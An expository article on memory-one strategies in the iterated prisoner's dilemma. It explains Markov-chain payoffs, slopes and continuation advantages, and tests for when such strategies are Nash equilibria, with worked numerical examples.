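# Memory-one strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the conditions that make them Nash equilibria

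## The repeated game and strategies that remember one round

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect do worse than two who both cooperate. Biologists, economists and mathematicians study the game as a model of reciprocity, because players who will meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection. A player using a *memory-one strategy* cooperates with a probability that depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Each round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities describe the strategy, apart from its first move. The question is which of these strategies are Nash equilibria, meaning that a player whose co-player uses the strategy can do no better than to use it too.

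### The single round

If both players cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. When only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, which makes steady mutual cooperation better for the pair than taking turns exploiting each other. The usual values for T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these values, two players who take turns average 2.5 each per round, and two steady cooperators get 3.

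In the one-shot game, defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the co-player defects, so defection is better either way. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, even if the players may randomise, because anyone who cooperates with positive probability would gain by defecting with certainty.

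The *donation game* is a special case that is easier to calculate with. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the co-player a benefit b, with b > c > 0, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. This game is *additive*, meaning that each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own move and one part that depends on the co-player's. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) relies heavily on the fact that long-run payoffs in additive games depend only on how often each player chooses each action, not on which moves coincide. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not additive, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator (3 instead of 5) but by only 1 against a defector (0 instead of 1).

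### What repetition adds

In the 1950s Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation to play a game of this kind several times in a row. The players seemed to cooperate more as they went on, although in the equilibrium of a single round both players defect. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak recount John Nash's reply that the experiment was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game from a single round. A strategy for a single round is a move (or a coin toss between moves), while a strategy for the repeated game is a rule that picks a move after every possible history, so a player's defection in one round can change what the co-player does in the next.

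It matters that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players knew, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, and with defection certain in the last round the one before it would hold no promise or threat either. The same reasoning then runs all the way back to the first round. The theory therefore assumes that after each round another one follows with probability δ, or, equivalently, that the game goes on forever and each round counts δ times as much as the one before. Write π(t) for a player's expected payoff in round t. The *discounted payoff* is

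(1 − δ) × [π(1) + δ π(2) + δ² π(3) + …].

The factor 1 − δ puts the sum on a per-round scale, so a player who gets 3 in every round has a discounted payoff of 3. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or 200 when δ = 0.995. As δ approaches 1, the discounted payoff converges to the *long-run average payoff*, the mean of π(1), …, π(n) as n grows without bound. Much of the work on memory-one strategies uses this average from the start.

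The discount factor δ affects whether a player gains by defecting. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the co-player's last move. Two such players cooperate forever and earn R = 3 per round. If one switches to always defecting, that player gets T once and P ever after, for a payoff of (1 − δ)T + δP, or 5 − 4δ with the customary values T = 5 and P = 1. Switching lowers that player's payoff whenever δ is above 1/2.

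### Four probabilities

Ten rounds of the game can unfold in 4¹⁰ ways, more than a million, and an unrestricted strategy may respond differently to each of them. A memory-one strategy needs only the vector

p = (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD),

where p_CD, for example, is the probability of cooperating after a round in which the player cooperated and the co-player defected. The player's own move always comes first. Where the opening matters, a fifth number p₀ gives the probability of cooperating in round one. If all four entries are 0 or 1 the strategy is deterministic, and there are 2⁴ = 16 of those. One more round of memory raises the count steeply, as Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, point out: a player who remembers two rounds needs sixteen probabilities, which makes 2¹⁶ deterministic strategies.

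Memory-one strategies include two smaller families. A *reactive strategy* depends only on the co-player's last move, so p_CC = p_DC and p_CD = p_DD. It can be written as (p_C, p_D), the probabilities of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and after the co-player defects. The difference r = p_C − p_D is the strategy's *reciprocity*, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores the co-player's moves. A *self-reactive strategy* depends only on the player's own last move, so p_CC = p_CD and p_DC = p_DD. For example, a player using (0, 0, 1, 1) alternates between cooperation and defection whatever the co-player does. The memory-one strategies form a four-dimensional cube, in which the reactive and self-reactive strategies each form a two-dimensional square. The two squares meet along a line of unconditional strategies, for which all four probabilities are equal.

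Here, "reactive" always describes a strategy that ignores the player's own last move, and "reciprocity" always means r, but usage of both words varies. In Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, "reactive" covers any strategy that responds to how many players chose each action in the last round, including the player's own action. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* call the full four-probability class "extended stochastic reactive strategies". The name reflects how the class developed. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the two-probability strategies in 1989 and widened the class to four probabilities in 1995. In *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019), players gradually adjust their propensity to cooperate as the game proceeds. Wolfe and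 Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use "reciprocity" for p_C alone and call r the "degree of reciprocity".

Six strategies come up again and again.

| Strategy | First move | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Reactive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
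| Generous tit-for-tat | C | 1 | g | 1 | g | yes |
| Grim | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

In the fourth row, g is the generosity, the chance of forgiving a defection. Glynatsi and colleagues set it at the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so g = 1/3. In the donation game both expressions reduce to 1 − c/b. Hilbe and colleagues use the name "generous tit-for-tat" more loosely, for any positive generosity below this threshold.

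A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats the last move if it earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S, so the player cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. Grim, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), prescribes defection after DC, when the player alone defected. This differs from the usual description of grim as cooperating until the opponent defects, but the difference matters only if the player defects first, for example by mistake.

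### The game as a Markov chain

If player 1 uses the memory-one strategy p and player 2 uses the memory-one strategy q, the probability of each possible next outcome depends only on the last outcome. A random process of this kind is called a *Markov chain*. Here the states are CC, CD, DC and DD, with player 1's move first.

The one place where it is easy to go wrong is the point of view. Player 2 also reads outcomes with the own move first, so the round that player 1 records as CD is DC for player 2. After that round player 1 cooperates with probability p_CD and player 2 with probability q_DC. The table gives each player's probability of cooperating after each outcome.

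| Last outcome | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC | q_CC |
| CD | p_CD | q_DC |
| DC | p_DC | q_CD |
| DD | p_DD | q_DD |

The players decide independently, so the probabilities multiply. If x and y are the two entries in a row, the next outcome is CC with probability xy, CD with probability x(1 − y), DC with probability (1 − x)y and DD with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). These four numbers form the corresponding row of the transition matrix M.

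The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* works through a match between the reactive strategies (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1). The second row of the transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving from CD to CC, CD, DC and DD. After CD, player 1 has just seen a defection and cooperates with probability 0.3, while player 2 has just seen cooperation and cooperates with probability 0.7, so the row is 0.21, 0.09, 0.49, 0.21. The most likely next outcome is DC, with the roles reversed, as one would expect when both players mostly copy each other's last move.

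Write v(t) for the row of four probabilities with which the outcomes occur in round t. The first moves determine v(1), and from then on v(t + 1) = v(t)M. A *stationary distribution* is a row v = (v_CC, v_CD, v_DC, v_DD) that one more round leaves unchanged:

v = vM, with v_CC + v_CD + v_DC + v_DD = 1.

If all eight response probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, there is exactly one such v, and v(t) approaches it from any start. Its entries are the long-run shares of rounds that end in each outcome, and the average payoffs follow at once:

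player 1: R v_CC + S v_CD + T v_DC + P v_DD
player 2: R v_CC + T v_CD + S v_DC + P v_DD.

William Press and Freeman Dyson later found a determinant that yields these payoffs without first solving for v. With discount factor δ, the weighted shares of the four outcomes are (1 − δ) v(1) (I − δM)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and these replace v in the payoff formulas. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) discounts this way first, then lets δ go to 1.

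### Two players who cooperate three times in four

Let both players use (0.9, 0.3). Reactive strategies make the calculation short, because each player's next move depends on the other's last move alone. If x is the long-run probability that either of them cooperates, then

x = 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.3) x.

Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.9 if the co-player cooperated in the previous round and 0.3 if the co-player defected. In the long run, each player's cooperation rate x satisfies x = 0.3 + 0.6x, so x = 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75, and each player cooperates in 75% of rounds.

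The payoff also depends on how often the two players cooperate in the same round. If both are reactive and all their response probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, their moves within a round are independent in the long run, so the stationary probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of the two moves. When each player cooperates in 75% of rounds, these products are 0.5625 for CC, 0.1875 each for CD and DC, and 0.0625 for DD. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2.6875 per round.

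When the strategies differ, the same reasoning gives two linear equations instead of one. In the chapter's match between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1), the cooperation rates are 9/16 and 7/16. The more forgiving player earns about 1.94 and the other about 2.57.

### When the first move matters

The equation for x also shows how fast the effect of the opening moves fades. If both players cooperate in round one, their cooperation probability runs 1, 0.9, 0.84, 0.804 and so on, and its distance from 0.75 shrinks by the factor r = 0.6 each round. Ten rounds after the first, that distance is below 0.002. The opening moves have no effect under the long-run average, but they always have some under discounting. For this pair at δ = 0.9, the discounted share of cooperation is about 80% if both open with cooperation and 59% if both open with defection. At δ = 0.99, the shares are about 76% and 73%.

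When tit-for-tat plays itself, r = 1, so the effect of the first moves never fades. Two tit-for-tat players who start with CC cooperate forever and earn 3 each per round. If they start with DD, they defect forever and earn 1. If one opens with C and the other with D, they swap moves every round and average 2.5. The equation v = vM has many solutions here, and the first moves determine which one applies. In the third case v(t) does not converge, because it alternates between CD and DC. Averaging over time solves this problem. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) notes that the time averages of v(t) converge to some stationary distribution for any two memory-one strategies.

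Another remedy is to let the players make mistakes. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, suppose that a player makes the opposite of the intended move with a small probability ε. Every response probability then lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the stationary distribution is unique. But even rare mistakes may change the outcome greatly. Tit-for-tat becomes (1 − ε, ε), and two such players cooperate at the rate ε/(2ε) = 1/2 however small ε is. Their average payoff is 2.25, compared with 3 if they always cooperated. If mistakes are more likely in one direction than the other, the cooperation rate can be anything between 0 and 1, so the payoff function is discontinuous at tit-for-tat. Grim and win-stay lose-shift differ only in p_DD, but with rare mistakes two grim players end up almost always defecting, while two win-stay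 lose-shift players almost always cooperate.

### Equilibrium in the repeated game

The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over unchanged, except that the strategies are now rules for the whole game. Write π(σ, p) for the payoff of a player who uses σ against a co-player who uses p. The strategy p is a *symmetric Nash equilibrium* if

π(p, p) ≥ π(σ, p) for every strategy σ.

The alternative σ may remember a hundred rounds or the whole history. Lesigang and colleagues stress that there are uncountably many such alternatives, so nobody can check them one at a time. Some of them lack an average payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues mention a player who cooperates once, defects twice, cooperates four times, and so on in ever longer blocks, so that the running average never settles.

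Always defect is an equilibrium by this definition, because nobody can earn more than P in any round against a co-player who never cooperates. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when the game is repeated, but repetition also allows others.

Being an equilibrium is also different from winning. Go back to (0.9, 0.3), which earns 2.6875 against itself. A player who switches to (0.7, 0.1) will outscore the co-player, 2.57 to 1.94, and still lose by the switch, because 2.57 is less than 2.6875. On this evidence (0.9, 0.3) might look stable. It is not. A player who switches to *always cooperate* meets cooperation 90% of the time and earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, slightly more than before. The profitable deviation here is to become nicer. (Whether it pays to raise or lower a single response probability is a matter of the sign of a slope, the rate at which the payoff changes with that probability.)

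In the discounted game, tit-for-tat can deter constant defection and still not be an equilibrium. Always defecting against it is unprofitable once δ exceeds 1/2. At δ = 0.6, for example, it earns only 2.6, compared with 3 for cooperating. But a player who alternates, starting with a defection, receives T, S, T, S and so on, for a discounted payoff of (T + δS)/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.6 this is 3.125, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium. Alternation remains profitable until δ reaches 2/3.

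The inequality in the definition is weak, so a strategy can be a Nash equilibrium even if other strategies do equally well against it. For example, always cooperating earns the same payoff against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does, but tit-for-tat is still an equilibrium when δ is high enough.

The best-known general result about such equilibria is the *folk theorem*. In Hilbe and colleagues' version, if δ is large enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least P can arise in a Nash equilibrium. The theorem concerns payoffs, and the strategies that produce them may be arbitrarily complicated, so we can't use it to determine whether a given vector of four probabilities is an equilibrium.

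## What a player gains by changing one response probability

Nobody can try every deviation from a strategy, so it is easier to start by changing one response probability, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the payoff rises or falls. The rate of change is the *slope* for that probability. The slopes are enough to find every equilibrium of a one-shot game, but not of the repeated game, because some outcomes may never occur while both players keep to their strategies.

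### Slopes in a single round

Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 with probability y. Player 1's expected payoff is

x [yR + (1 − y)S] + (1 − x) [yT + (1 − y)P].

As a function of x this is a straight line with slope

y(R − T) + (1 − y)(S − P).

The slope does not depend on x. If it is positive, player 1 does best with x = 1; if it is negative, with x = 0; if it is zero, every x is equally good. In equilibrium, each player's slope must be at least zero if that player cooperates with probability 1, at most zero if the probability is 0, and zero if it lies in between. Because each player's payoff is linear in their own probability, any pair of probabilities that meets these conditions is an equilibrium.

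In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the slope is −2y − (1 − y) = −(1 + y). It is negative for every y, so both players defect.

The Snowdrift game has the ranking T > R > S > P, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. With T = 1.2, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, the slope of a player's payoff with respect to their own probability of cooperating is 0.5 − 0.7y, where y is the other player's probability of cooperating. The game has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and a symmetric one in which both cooperate with probability 5/7.

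In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probability has to make the other player's slope zero. Correia, Leestmaker and colleagues (2021) work this out in *Asymmetric games on networks* for the Battle of the Sexes, where two colleagues want to attend the same talk but prefer different ones. If attending together is worth 1 to the player whose favourite it is and 1/2 to the other, and attending separately is worth 0, then each goes to their own favourite talk with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, because that makes the other player indifferent. Each expects 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 they would get if both attended the other player's favourite.

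### Instructions from a device

Correia and Stoof (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in the Response Strategy of Correlated Games*, use slopes to study players who receive advice. A *correlation device*, such as a traffic light, draws one of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD with known probabilities and tells each player only that player's own move. If it draws CD, player 1 hears C and player 2 hears D. A player follows the instruction C with probability P_FC and the instruction D with probability P_FD, and otherwise does the opposite. These two numbers are the player's response probabilities. The expected payoff is

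C_C · P_FC + C_D · P_FD + C_E,

where C_C and C_D are the slopes and C_E collects the terms that contain neither probability.

To find C_C, write d_CC, d_CD and so on for the device's probabilities, and f_C and f_D for the probabilities with which the co-player follows each instruction. Player 1 hears C if the device has drawn CC or CD. By following, player 1 cooperates instead of defecting, which changes the payoff by R − T if the co-player cooperates and by S − P if the co-player defects. After CC the co-player also hears C and cooperates with probability f_C. After CD the co-player hears D and cooperates with probability 1 − f_D. So

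C_C = d_CC [f_C (R − T) + (1 − f_C)(S − P)] + d_CD [(1 − f_D)(R − T) + f_D (S − P)],

which is the expression that Correia and Stoof (2018) obtain in the appendix to their preprint. For the instruction D, following means defecting, so the payoff differences change sign:

C_D = d_DC [f_C (T − R) + (1 − f_C)(P − S)] + d_DD [(1 − f_D)(T − R) + f_D (P − S)].

Each of the two response probabilities can be 0, 1 or something in between, which gives nine possible types of symmetric equilibrium. For the Snowdrift game with a device that treats the players alike, Correia and Stoof find that seven of them occur, depending on the device's probabilities. In three of these, both players always follow the instructions, never follow them, or follow both with intermediate probabilities that reproduce the ordinary mixed equilibrium without the device. In the other four, they always or never follow one instruction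 and follow the other some of the time. The two missing types are "always follow C, never follow D", which means always cooperating, and its reverse, which means always defecting. Neither is an equilibrium in the Snowdrift game, because when both players cooperate or both defect, either one would gain by switching.

Suppose the device draws CC with probability 0.1, CD and DC with probability 0.25 each, and DD with probability 0.4. If both players always followed its recommendations, C_D would be 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.15, so a player told to defect would do better to cooperate. The players can settle on always following a recommendation to cooperate and following a recommendation to defect with probability 13/28, or about 0.46, which makes C_D zero and C_C about 0.011.

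If both players always follow the traffic light and neither wants to stop, they are in a *correlated equilibrium*. A light that draws CD and DC with probability 1/2 each produces such an equilibrium. With T = 1.2 and S = 0.5, each player then averages 0.85, slightly less than the 0.857 from the mixed equilibrium. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.23, another case that Correia and Stoof examine, each player averages 0.865 with the light and only 0.47 in the mixed equilibrium.

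In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T and S − P are both negative, so every bracket in C_C is negative and every bracket in C_D is positive, whatever the co-player does. As long as the device sometimes gives each instruction, the only equilibrium is to always defect, disobeying C and obeying D. No device can change this, because its probabilities are fixed in advance and defecting today does not make the co-player less likely to receive C.

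### When the players produce the instructions themselves

In the repeated game, the last outcome takes the place of the instruction. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* also calls the four entries of a memory-one strategy "response probabilities". There are four instead of two because a player now sees the whole outcome rather than half of it. More importantly, the players' own strategies, rather than an outside device, determine how often each outcome occurs, so a player who changes p_CC also changes how often CC comes up.

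The payoff is therefore no longer a straight line in each probability. It is nearly as simple, though. Let o be one of the four outcomes and let z be the player's probability of cooperating after o. Suppose that o keeps recurring, and cut the game into cycles, each starting just after one occurrence of o and ending with the next. The player uses z exactly once per cycle, at the start. If the player cooperates then, let G_C be the expected total payoff over the cycle and L_C its expected length in rounds. If the player defects, call them G_D and L_D. None of these four numbers depends on z. The long-run average payoff is the expected payoff of a cycle divided by its expected length:

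π(z) = [z G_C + (1 − z) G_D] / [z L_C + (1 − z) L_D].

This is a ratio of two linear functions of z. Its derivative is G_C L_D − G_D L_C divided by the square of the denominator. The derivative's numerator does not contain z, so the slope has the same sign for every value of z. Raising z increases the player's payoff if G_C/L_C is greater than G_D/L_D, that is, if cycles that begin with cooperation yield more per round than cycles that begin with defection.

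Other papers reach the same result by algebra. *Solving the prisoner in memory-one strategies* (Kruml, 2016) derives the ratio from determinants. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2019) writes the payoff as a ratio of two quadratic expressions in the four probabilities, with no squared terms. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) also proves the result for discounted payoffs and adds that the two players' payoffs move along a straight line when one probability changes.

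A player changing only one probability can therefore rely on the sign of the slope, however large the change. This rule does not extend to changing two probabilities at once, because the quadratic expressions contain products such as p_CC p_DD. Nor does it extend to a player who uses the same strategy against several different co-players. The payoff is then an average of several ratios, and if one rises in z while another falls, the average may peak at an intermediate value of z.

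### The continuation advantage

The quotient rule also gives the size of the slope. Write L for the expected length of a cycle, the denominator above. Then

slope = (1/L) × [(G_C − G_D) − π (L_C − L_D)].

An outcome that recurs every L rounds on average makes up a share 1/L of all rounds, so the first factor is the outcome's long-run frequency v_o. The bracket compares cooperating once after o with defecting once after o, if the player returns to the same strategy afterwards. The difference G_C − G_D is the extra payoff up to the next occurrence of o, when the player is back in the same position. If the cycle after cooperation takes longer, the player has used up extra rounds, and each of them counts against cooperation at the average payoff π. The bracket is the *continuation advantage* A(o): the long-run gain from cooperating rather than defecting once after o. So

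slope for p_o = v_o × A(o).

Kruml's determinants split in the same way into a factor for the frequency and a factor that alone determines the sign. With discounting, the formula has the same form, but v_o becomes the discounted share and the slope is multiplied by δ, because the response comes one round after the outcome.

When both players use tit-for-tat in the discounted game, a player who defects once after CC and then returns to tit-for-tat alternates between T and S from then on. With the usual payoffs, the continuation advantage after CC is (3δ − 2)/(1 − δ²), which changes sign at δ = 2/3, the threshold already found for alternation. It grows without limit as δ approaches 1, because a single defection permanently changes play. For long-run averages, the continuation advantage is finite only if the two strategies settle into the same long-run pattern after any outcome, as they do whenever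 the stationary distribution is unique.

To calculate A(o) it helps to give each outcome a *relative value* h(o), the expected total by which later payoffs exceed the average π, given that the last outcome was o. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) sets out this definition for Markov decision processes, in which one decision-maker's actions influence which state comes next. A player facing a fixed memory-one strategy is in just this situation, with the last outcome as the state. (What that literature calls the advantage of an action compares it with the player's usual mixture of actions, not with the opposite action.) If the co-player cooperates with probability y after o, then

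A(o) = y [(R + h(CC)) − (T + h(DC))] + (1 − y) [(S + h(CD)) − (P + h(DD))].

This is the one-shot slope with the relative value of each outcome added to its payoff. Without the relative values, the slope gives only the effect on the next round, which is always negative in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can therefore be worthwhile only because of differences in the relative values h.

When two players both use the reactive strategy (0.9, 0.3), each averages 2.6875. After CC the co-player cooperates with probability 0.9, so cooperating rather than defecting lowers the player's payoff in the next round by 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. In the round after that, the co-player's probability of cooperating is 0.6 higher, which raises the player's payoff by about 1.90. The player is then more likely to cooperate in return, which lowers the payoff by 0.65, and the co-player's response to that raises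 it by 0.70. These losses and gains continue to alternate and shrink, and they add up to a net gain of about 0.078.

| Last outcome | Share of rounds | Effect on next round only | Continuation advantage | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.5625 | −1.9 | 0.078 | 0.044 |
| CD | 0.1875 | −1.9 | 0.078 | 0.015 |
| DC | 0.1875 | −1.3 | 1.016 | 0.190 |
| DD | 0.0625 | −1.3 | 1.016 | 0.063 |

All four slopes are positive, so a player would gain by raising any of the four probabilities. (In the donation game the sign of the continuation advantage against a reactive co-player is simply that of br − c.)

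### Large changes

The slope describes small changes, but there is also an exact formula for changes of any size. Suppose the co-player uses q and the player considers switching from p to another memory-one strategy σ. Let w_o be the share of rounds that end in o when the player uses σ. Now imagine a player who uses σ for the first n rounds and p from then on. If this player keeps to σ for one round longer, the probability of cooperating in that round is σ_o instead of p_o, and everything afterwards follows p. The change is worth (σ_o − p_o) A(o) in total. After many rounds of σ, the last outcome is o with probability w_o, so each further round of σ adds the same amount on average:

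π(σ, q) − π(p, q) = Σ w_o (σ_o − p_o) A(o), summed over the four outcomes.

This formula uses the continuation advantages of the old strategy p and the frequencies of the new one. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) contains a short proof, which takes the equation that defines the relative values and averages it over the deviator's stationary distribution, so that the relative values cancel. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) gives a similar proof and mentions another approach, which starts from an older result by Kakade and Langford for discounted payoffs and lets the discount factor go to 1.

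The formula matches the known payoffs for (0.9, 0.3). A player who switches to always cooperate sees CC in 90% of rounds and CD in 10%. The formula gives a gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.078125 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.078125 = 0.0125, which raises the payoff from 2.6875 to 2.7. A player who switches to always defect sees DC in 30% of rounds and DD in 70%. The formula gives 0.3 × (−0.9) × 1.015625 + 0.7 × (−0.3) × 1.015625 = −0.4875, which lowers the payoff from 2.6875 to 2.2.

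The slope formula is the special case of a small change to one entry. If σ differs from p only by ε after outcome o, the payoff changes by ε w_o A(o). Dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero turns w_o into v_o, which gives the slope formula. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) derives it this way. In reinforcement learning, results of this kind are called policy gradient theorems, after *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000).

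### Outcomes that never occur

If all four outcomes occur in the long run when p plays itself, each slope has the same sign as the corresponding continuation advantage. If the slopes also meet the conditions from the one-shot game, then A(o) is at least zero where p_o is 1, at most zero where p_o is 0, and zero in between. A deviator can only lower a p_o of 1 and only raise a p_o of 0, so no term in the sum can be positive, and no memory-one strategy does better against p than p itself. If all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, every continuation advantage must be zero, so the player gets the same payoff whatever they do. A strategy that has this effect on its co-player is called an equalizer. McAvoy and colleagues prove a corresponding result with discounting. If a player's probabilities are all strictly between 0 and 1 and no small change improves their payoff, they are already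 using a best response.

If an outcome o never occurs, its frequency is zero, so its slope is also zero, however large the continuation advantage is. But a deviator may bring about that outcome, and then p_o matters a great deal. We therefore distinguish three conditions that p might satisfy when it plays itself.

The slope test is the weakest of the three conditions. It requires only that the slopes at p have the right signs. Every Nash equilibrium passes it, because otherwise a small change to one probability would raise the player's payoff. Nash equilibrium is stronger, since it rules out every profitable deviation. The sign test is the strongest. It requires that, for every outcome o, including those that never occur, A(o) be at least zero where p_o = 1, at most zero where p_o = 0, and zero where p_o is in between. A strategy that passes the sign test is a Nash equilibrium by the formula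 for large changes. Deviators with longer memories do no better, because the value of each departure from p depends only on the last outcome, even if the choice to depart depends on earlier ones.

The strategy p = (1, 0.5, 0, 0.6) passes the slope test but is not a Nash equilibrium. Two players who use it end up in mutual cooperation from any start, because they can reach CC from DD and they stay in CC once they reach it. Each therefore averages 3 per round. If one of them defects once after CC and then returns to p, the defection earns 5 instead of 3, but the players take 8.44 rounds on average, counting the defection itself, to get back to CC. Over that time the defector collects 22.44 in total, about 2.9 less than the 25.33 that steady cooperation would have earned.

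Now suppose the player never returns to cooperating. The co-player cooperates with probability 0.5 after cooperating while the player defected, and with probability 0.6 after mutual defection. The co-player's long-run rate of cooperation y satisfies y = 0.5y + 0.6(1 − y), which gives y = 6/11. Always defecting earns 5 × 6/11 + 1 × 5/11 = 35/11, or about 3.18 per round, more than the 3 from cooperating.

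We can find where the profit comes from by setting h(CC) = 0 and solving the equations for the other outcomes. This gives h(DC) = h(DD) = −4.89 and h(CD) = −9.89, and we can then calculate the continuation advantages from these values.

| Last outcome | p_o | Share of rounds | Continuation advantage | Slope | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | 2.89 | 2.89 | passes |
| CD | 0.5 | 0 | −6 | 0 | fails |
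| DC | 0 | 0 | −1.56 | 0 | passes |
| DD | 0.6 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | fails |

A player who always defects sees DC in 6/11 of all rounds and DD in 5/11. After DC, p also prescribes defection, so nothing changes. After DD, the probability of cooperating drops from 0.6 to 0, which contributes 5/11 × (−0.6) × (−2/3) = 2/11. This is the whole difference between 35/11 and 3. Cooperating after mutual defection can help restore cooperation, but the player risks cooperating alone, and against this co-player the expected loss outweighs the expected gain.

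No change to a single probability would reveal this. Lowering p_DD alone has no effect, because DD never occurs. Lowering p_CC alone always reduces the player's payoff, and lowering it to 0 gives 2.66. The player gains only by lowering both. McAvoy and colleagues mention the general difficulty that a large step towards a best response may raise the payoff even though small steps in that direction reduce it. Here, if a player moves in a straight line from p towards always defect, the payoff first falls to about 2.86 and rises above 3 only after more than 56% of the way.

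The profitable large change can also be towards cooperation. In an example from *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, the co-player uses (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015). Always defecting earns 1.06 against this strategy, and no small change improves on it. Always cooperating earns 2.57. A player who starts to cooperate waits 56 rounds on average for the co-player to cooperate too, and mutual cooperation then lasts 333 rounds on average, so a player who tries cooperation once and gives up gets almost none of the benefit.

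Since the sign test is only sufficient, a strategy may fail it and still be a Nash equilibrium. Changing the last entry of the counterexample from 0.6 to 0.4 gives such a strategy, p = (1, 0.5, 0, 0.4). Its continuation advantages after CC, CD, DC and DD are 11.5, −6, 2.75 and 1. The last three fail the test because each has the wrong sign or should be zero. But a player who uses the tit-for-tat responses (1, 0, 1, 0) against p also ends up in mutual cooperation and earns 3, and the continuation advantages are then 4, −3, 0.5 and −0.2, which are the signs required for those responses. So nobody can earn more than 3 against p, and p itself earns 3. Its poor responses are to outcomes that never occur, so they don't reduce the player's payoff as long as the co-player doesn't deviate.

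Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), only just passes the sign test with the usual payoffs. If a player defects once after CC and then returns to the strategy, both players defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after. The defector receives 5 + 1 over two rounds instead of 3 + 3, so the continuation advantage after CC is zero. It is also zero after DD, where the co-player is equally certain to cooperate. After CD or DC the co-player is certain to defect, and cooperating once would lose the player 3 by delaying the return to mutual cooperation by a round. In the discounted game, an equilibrium is called subgame perfect if the prescribed response is optimal after every possible history. With long-run averages, win-stay lose-shift meets that standard at T = 5. If T were any higher, a single defection after CC would raise the defector's total payoff, and the strategy would fail even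 the slope test.

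## Which deviations have to be checked

When the sign test does not settle whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium, one has to compare what the strategy earns against itself with what deviators would earn against it. Only the 32 deterministic memory-one strategies need to be checked as deviators. This is because every deviator earns the same against a memory-one co-player as some memory-one strategy, and at least one of the 32 earns as much as any other memory-one strategy would. For most strategies of interest, four comparisons are enough.

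### Replacing a long memory with a short one

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that if player X uses a memory-one strategy, player Y can replace a strategy that remembers the whole match with a memory-one strategy without changing either player's average payoff. After each of the four possible outcomes of a round, the replacement cooperates with a probability equal to how often Y cooperated after that outcome over a long match with the original strategy.

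The replacement works because X reacts only to the last outcome. After CC, for example, X's next move is independent of anything else Y remembers. The probability that both cooperate next is therefore X's probability of cooperating after CC times Y's average rate of cooperation after CC, regardless of how Y chooses its moves. The vector v of the shares of the four outcomes in the original match therefore satisfies v = vM, where M is the transition matrix for X and the replacement. The payoffs depend only on v.

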